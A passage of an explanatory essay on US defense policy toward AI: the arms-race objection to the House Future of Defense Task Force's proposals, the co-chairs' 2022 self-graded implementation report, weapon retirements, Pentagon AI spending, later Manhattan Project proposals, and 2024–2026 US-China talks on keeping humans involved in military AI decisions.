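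Now suppose that losing is less terrible, worth 80 points instead of 20. Two careful countries get 90 each, and a country that rushes while the other stays careful gets only 80, so neither has a reason to rush first. Fear of losing caused much of the rushing in the original game. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a similar result with a more general model, in which more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the risk of disaster.

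The task force wrote that the winner of the AI race would gain a "perhaps insurmountable" advantage. Moulton said at Hudson that if China won, many freedoms Americans take for granted would no longer be standard in the world. People who believe this will see very little value in coming second. They may be right, but the belief still makes skipping tests more tempting.

Telling people that they are behind may add to the temptation to develop AI unsafely. Moulton told the Hudson audience that the report "says that we are behind and we will lose" without dramatic changes. The report's text is milder and mostly describes a shrinking American lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they trailed their opponent. They also responded to their opponent's earlier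 choices. These results are consistent with the critics' worry, but they are only suggestive because players in an experiment are not governments.

Scharre's examples suggest that even an organization as slow as the Pentagon can rush. The F-35 took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. Because of schedule pressure, developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The task force asked for a "less risk-averse" Pentagon, meaning one that would accept some failed projects. But it did not distinguish this from accepting untested weapons, and none of the three measures in the Manhattan Project recommendation called for more safety testing.

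### Replies to the race objection

Commenters on the LessWrong post thought it made the report sound harsher than it was. One looked up some of the quotations and found that the task force twice supported extending New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The same reader pointed to a passage in which the task force preferred "statecraft" to "the proliferation of war craft". Another replied that New START covers only nuclear systems. A third thought an armed services committee's adversarial outlook was "part of their job description" but still a problem. One commenter took some comfort from the passage about a global compact on AI.

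The report's passage on interests shared with China is somewhat friendlier than its recommendations. The task force's members hoped that these interests would allow for both diplomacy and "financial leverage to drive outcomes". Leverage is a way to get what you want from a rival, so the passage is not quite a call for cooperation, but it does show that the members did not regard war as certain.

The treaty recommendation is the stronger reply, because an agreement is the obvious way out of the game above. But the task force wanted the treaty to limit harmful uses of AI and protect privacy, which would not stop two governments from rushing to build AI. A treaty to prevent that would need to let each government check on the other, because even in the friendlier version of the game, a country that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing too.

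The task force asked for "transparency", but not all transparency helps. In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two rival firms to keep to a safe pace. A government would probably gain most from seeing how carefully its rival tests, and Scharre similarly suggests that countries voluntarily share information about their testing. He thinks the United States should invest in testing and avoid claims of an "AI arms race" that might encourage others to take shortcuts, but not that it should stop competing.

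The best argument for the task force is that China would have raced anyway. Three years before the report, its government had announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. If China rushes whatever the United States does, American restraint in the first game only lowers the American score from 48 to 16. The race objection therefore depends on whether American words and programs change what China does. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that a large American project could provoke the race it was meant to win, and cites the House report as an early call to win one. A report by eight House members, with no money attached, was unlikely to provoke a race by itself, but a funded national project would be much harder for Beijing to ignore.

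## How the objections held up, 2021–2026

The first evidence on whether the critics were right came in March 2022, when the co-chairs, Moulton and Banks (2022), published a report on how far Congress and the executive branch had carried out the task force's plan. They divided the 14 recommendations into 55 parts. They rated 14 parts as fully or nearly implemented and 34 as partly implemented or started. The other 7 had not advanced or faced significant barriers. The announcement from Moulton's office, *Moulton and Banks Release Future of Defense Task Force Implementation Report* (2022), gives the first two figures but omits the third.

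### The co-chairs grade their own plan

The co-chairs modeled their five grades on those of a cybersecurity commission that had also reviewed its own proposals. A part earned "full" if a law, executive order or similar action had put it completely into effect, and "near full" if most of it was in place and the rest was on the way. "Partial" meant that some was in place or coming. "Starting" required only "significant effort to begin codifying the recommendation", or writing it into law or official policy. The bottom grade was for parts that nobody was working on or that faced serious barriers.

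"Starting" was easy to earn. The co-chairs gave it to civics lessons in public schools because two bills on the subject were before Congress. Their middle group of 34 therefore mixes working programs with bills that might never pass. The most disputed proposals also did worse than the totals suggest:

| What the task force wanted | Grade | What the co-chairs cited |
|---|---|---|
| Every major program evaluates an AI or autonomous alternative | Starting | A report to Congress on autonomy in major weapon systems |
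| Every new major program is AI-ready | None | Congress expected this, but no bill required it |
| More ability to evaluate nearly finished technologies | Partial | An order to recruit software experts |
| A global treaty on AI | Starting | Pentagon ethics guidelines, European rules and a UNESCO text |
| Outside studies of legacy platforms | Near full | A Pentagon review that Congress's auditors would check |

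Banks had thought the AI-alternative rule might be the most significant line in the 2020 report. The resulting provision was section 246 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. According to the negotiators' explanation in the Congressional Record (2021), the House had first wanted a Pentagon strategy for "maneuver autonomy" in major weapon systems by fiscal 2025, along with a progress report. The co-chairs described the final section only as a report. The section might encourage the Pentagon to use more autonomy, but program managers could still ignore AI alternatives.

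The co-chairs gave the AI-ready rule the bottom grade, which was perhaps too harsh. Section 226 of the same law required the Pentagon to review where it could use AI in its weapons and operations, and to set performance objectives for "AI and digital readiness". The grade is defensible because objectives are weaker than a condition for buying a weapon. But section 226 came closer to what the task force wanted than the autonomy report did, even though the autonomy report received a better grade.

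Some of the higher grades are hard to justify. The task force had asked the government to "bolster and expand" a Homeland Security group on technology supply chains, and the co-chairs gave full marks because the group's charter had been extended by six months. They gave "near full" to the recommendation that each military service spend one percent of its budget on integrating new technology, citing a record request of about $112 billion for all military research and development. That request didn't require any service to spend a set share on integration.

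The evidence of American leadership on a treaty was weaker still. The co-chairs wrote that the European Union had "recently created binding regulations" on AI, but the document they cited was only a proposal. The EU adopted its AI law in 2024 and exempted military uses. UNESCO's text on AI ethics had the support of 193 countries, but it was not binding, and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

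Moulton seemed more interested in partnerships by then. In Bloomberg Government's *Defense Technology Alliances Get Bipartisan Boost in House Panel*, he said the United States should reach out to countries that lead in technology and should establish norms for using it. His example was Turkey, whose armed drones Ukraine was using against Russian tanks. Working with Turkey might help Ukraine, but it had little to do with getting China to sign a treaty.

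### The legacy study

The "near full" grade for the legacy recommendation was based on section 146 of the same NDAA. The text began in a draft by the committee's chairman, Adam Smith, as Sherman reported in *Draft legislation would mandate sweeping scrub of entire major weapon system inventory* (2021). The co-chairs said task force members had "successfully commissioned" the study.

Section 146 called for a much smaller exercise than the outside studies the task force had asked for. The Pentagon would review its own methods for deciding when a weapon had outlived its use, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would check the work within 180 days. The negotiators also expected a list of the major weapons the Pentagon had dropped since 2010 and those it planned to drop by the end of 2035, but they left out the panel that was supposed to recommend retirements.

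Lofgren had complained that RAND was too institutional to propose anything drastic. Congress instead gave the job to the Pentagon, which is more institutional than RAND. Still, a list of planned retirements through 2035 could have been useful because it would have named specific weapons, which the task force had avoided doing.

Inside Defense reported that the deadline was March 2023. Neither the briefing nor the GAO's assessment appears to be public. The Pentagon may have briefed the committees privately, as is common, but that would put little pressure on a member of Congress protecting a local factory. By 2024 a separate law required the Pentagon to tell Congress which major weapons it proposed to retire over the next five years and to explain each choice.

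In 2022 the co-chairs wrote that "the fight to retire outdated legacy systems is just beginning" and that actual retirements had to follow the study. None had yet resulted from it, so a reader who saw only "near full" would have overestimated the progress.

### What Congress let the Pentagon retire

Congress sometimes let the military retire equipment. The House version of the 2022 NDAA would have stopped the Air Force from retiring the RC-26B, a small surveillance plane flown by the Air National Guard, but the final law dropped the ban. The Air Force had already certified that the plane had no federal military mission, and the negotiators called keeping it in service from year to year "an unsustainable policy". They still asked for another briefing, including options for keeping the plane or giving it to another agency.

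The Air Force wanted to retire its older Block 20 F-22s, which it used mostly for training, and spend the savings on newer aircraft. *Senate Report 117-130* describes a committee bill for fiscal 2023 that would have prohibited retiring them, along with some cuts to the E-3 radar plane. Congress kept the F-22s in service.

This looks like the behavior the Times and O'Hanlon had warned about, but the Air Force had not made its case well. Inside Defense's *Key Issues SDA non-traditional contractors GAO on NGI Maven AI*, a daily news summary, reports the GAO's finding that the Air Force had not considered what it needed to before asking to retire the jets. A careful outside study can therefore support keeping an old weapon as well as scrapping it, though the co-chairs had talked about studies mainly as a way to overcome Congress's reluctance.

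The argument continued in 2025, when the Air Force asked to retire all its remaining A-10s, a ground-attack plane from the 1970s. In the NDAA for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered it to keep at least 103 of them until the end of September 2026. The order only delayed full retirement, but keeping the planes longer still costs money.

Congress could also authorize more of both old and new weapons, which was easier than choosing between them. For fiscal 2022 the Pentagon identified $2.8 billion in savings from retirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 NDAA*. Congress then authorized $14.7 billion more for buying equipment than the administration had requested, more than five times those savings. Ships, aircraft and ground vehicles received some of the largest increases. Not all of this went to old designs, but the administration objected when the Senate committee restored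 money for "vulnerable and costly platforms". Moulton had argued that retirements would pay for new technology even if the budget stopped growing, but the budget kept growing, so his claim went untested.

### Money for new technology and AI

The early figures support Lofgren's prediction that money would move slowly. The task force wanted the Pentagon to spend 3.4 percent of its budget on science and technology research. By the co-chairs' figures, the share was 2.07 percent in fiscal 2020, 2.1 percent in 2021 and 2.23 percent in 2022. Even at the faster 2022 rate of increase, reaching the target would have taken about nine more years.

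The task force had also asked for ten times as much money for the Pentagon's successful innovation offices. In fiscal 2022 Congress authorized $31.8 million for the Defense Innovation Unit, 22 percent more than the year before but only 9 percent more than in 2020. Funding for AFWERX, the Air Force's equivalent, was lower than in 2020. The co-chairs graded this part "partial".

Two years later Congress far exceeded the target for one of these offices, giving the Defense Innovation Unit nearly $1 billion for fiscal 2024. House appropriators had pushed for the increase, although Lofgren had expected appropriators to be especially hard to persuade. The increase is an exception to his prediction, but it doesn't show that the task force persuaded them.

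AI spending is harder to follow because the Pentagon changed how it presented the numbers. Its fiscal 2021 request, sent to Congress several months before the task force reported, included $841 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy. For fiscal 2026, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems.

The two requests count different things, which accounts for at least some of the apparent fivefold increase. The 2021 figure for AI covered efforts such as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video. The 2026 figure includes about $9.4 billion for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, so a drone with a pilot on the ground can count toward the total even if it uses little AI. The choice of definition can change the total by a factor of two. Bloomberg Government's estimate of $5 billion for AI research in fiscal 2020 was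 twice the Pentagon's combined figure for the following year.

Spending on uncrewed weapons probably grew a lot. The war in Ukraine is a more likely cause than the task force, because officers saw every day what cheap drones could do. As in 2020, the money went to many separate programs.

### A second call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 another bipartisan group, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed something much closer to the original. The commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or beat people at every kind of mental work. It wanted the government to offer long contracts to AI, cloud computing and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating for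 supplies.

The commission was separate from the task force, and using the same comparison does not prove that one influenced the other. The commission's proposal fixed two of the faults critics had found in 2020 by stating a single objective and calling for a funded program instead of rules for buying weapons. The objective was AGI, which experts define differently.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the idea to Reuters. He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power, and that China was racing toward AGI. On this view, the United States had to move quickly even if it disliked the race. He also considered the shortage of energy for data centers a serious obstacle and thought a national program could help remove it by speeding up permits.

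Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt had run Google and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They argued that China would act to stop the United States from building a system that might give Washington lasting control. The project would need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. If Beijing believed the project was close to success, it could sabotage the computers with cyberattacks or even bomb the buildings. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and Germany had no practical way to attack its plants in Tennessee and Washington state.

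The race objection of 2020 was mainly that fear would make both countries careless. Hendrycks and his coauthors went further and warned that a country that expects to lose might attack before the race is over. They still wanted the United States to compete, for example by making more AI chips at home.

Helberg's case depends on whether China already had a crash program for AGI. Soon after the commission reported, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that its members had given little evidence of such a program. China had clearly set out to lead in AI, but that does not mean it had committed the state's resources to AGI.

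President Trump used the Manhattan Project comparison again in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to apply AI to scientific research. It involved the national laboratories, several of which date to the Manhattan Project. But his order was about speeding up science and did not make AGI the goal.

### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not agree to a new round of talks on AI safety until a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former American officials told Chow that talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government can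 want that information even if it does not intend to slow down.

According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, the first session had taken place by the time Xi visited the United States in September 2026, although Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The two presidents then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

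A channel between the two governments could help in a crisis by letting one ask the other about an AI system's alarming behavior before assuming an attack. The channel would do less to reduce the temptation to skip safety tests.

Progress after that was modest. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 10 November describing conversations "at a technical level" and saying, "we don't have anything to announce on it." Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. The treaty recommendation had assumed that the United States would lead and would then have to bring in countries such as China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) instead shows Xi calling for cooperation while Trump resisted global rules, though it is easy to call for cooperation before anyone proposes terms.

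The main result from Shenzhen was an understanding on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding was broader than the one reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Eight days after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

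The word "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switches on a system that then picks its own targets. In 2020, the task force had complained that Pentagon guidance was similarly vague. China and the Pentagon would also struggle to check whether each other's drones wait for a person's approval, because either side could change the software without altering anything visible from outside.
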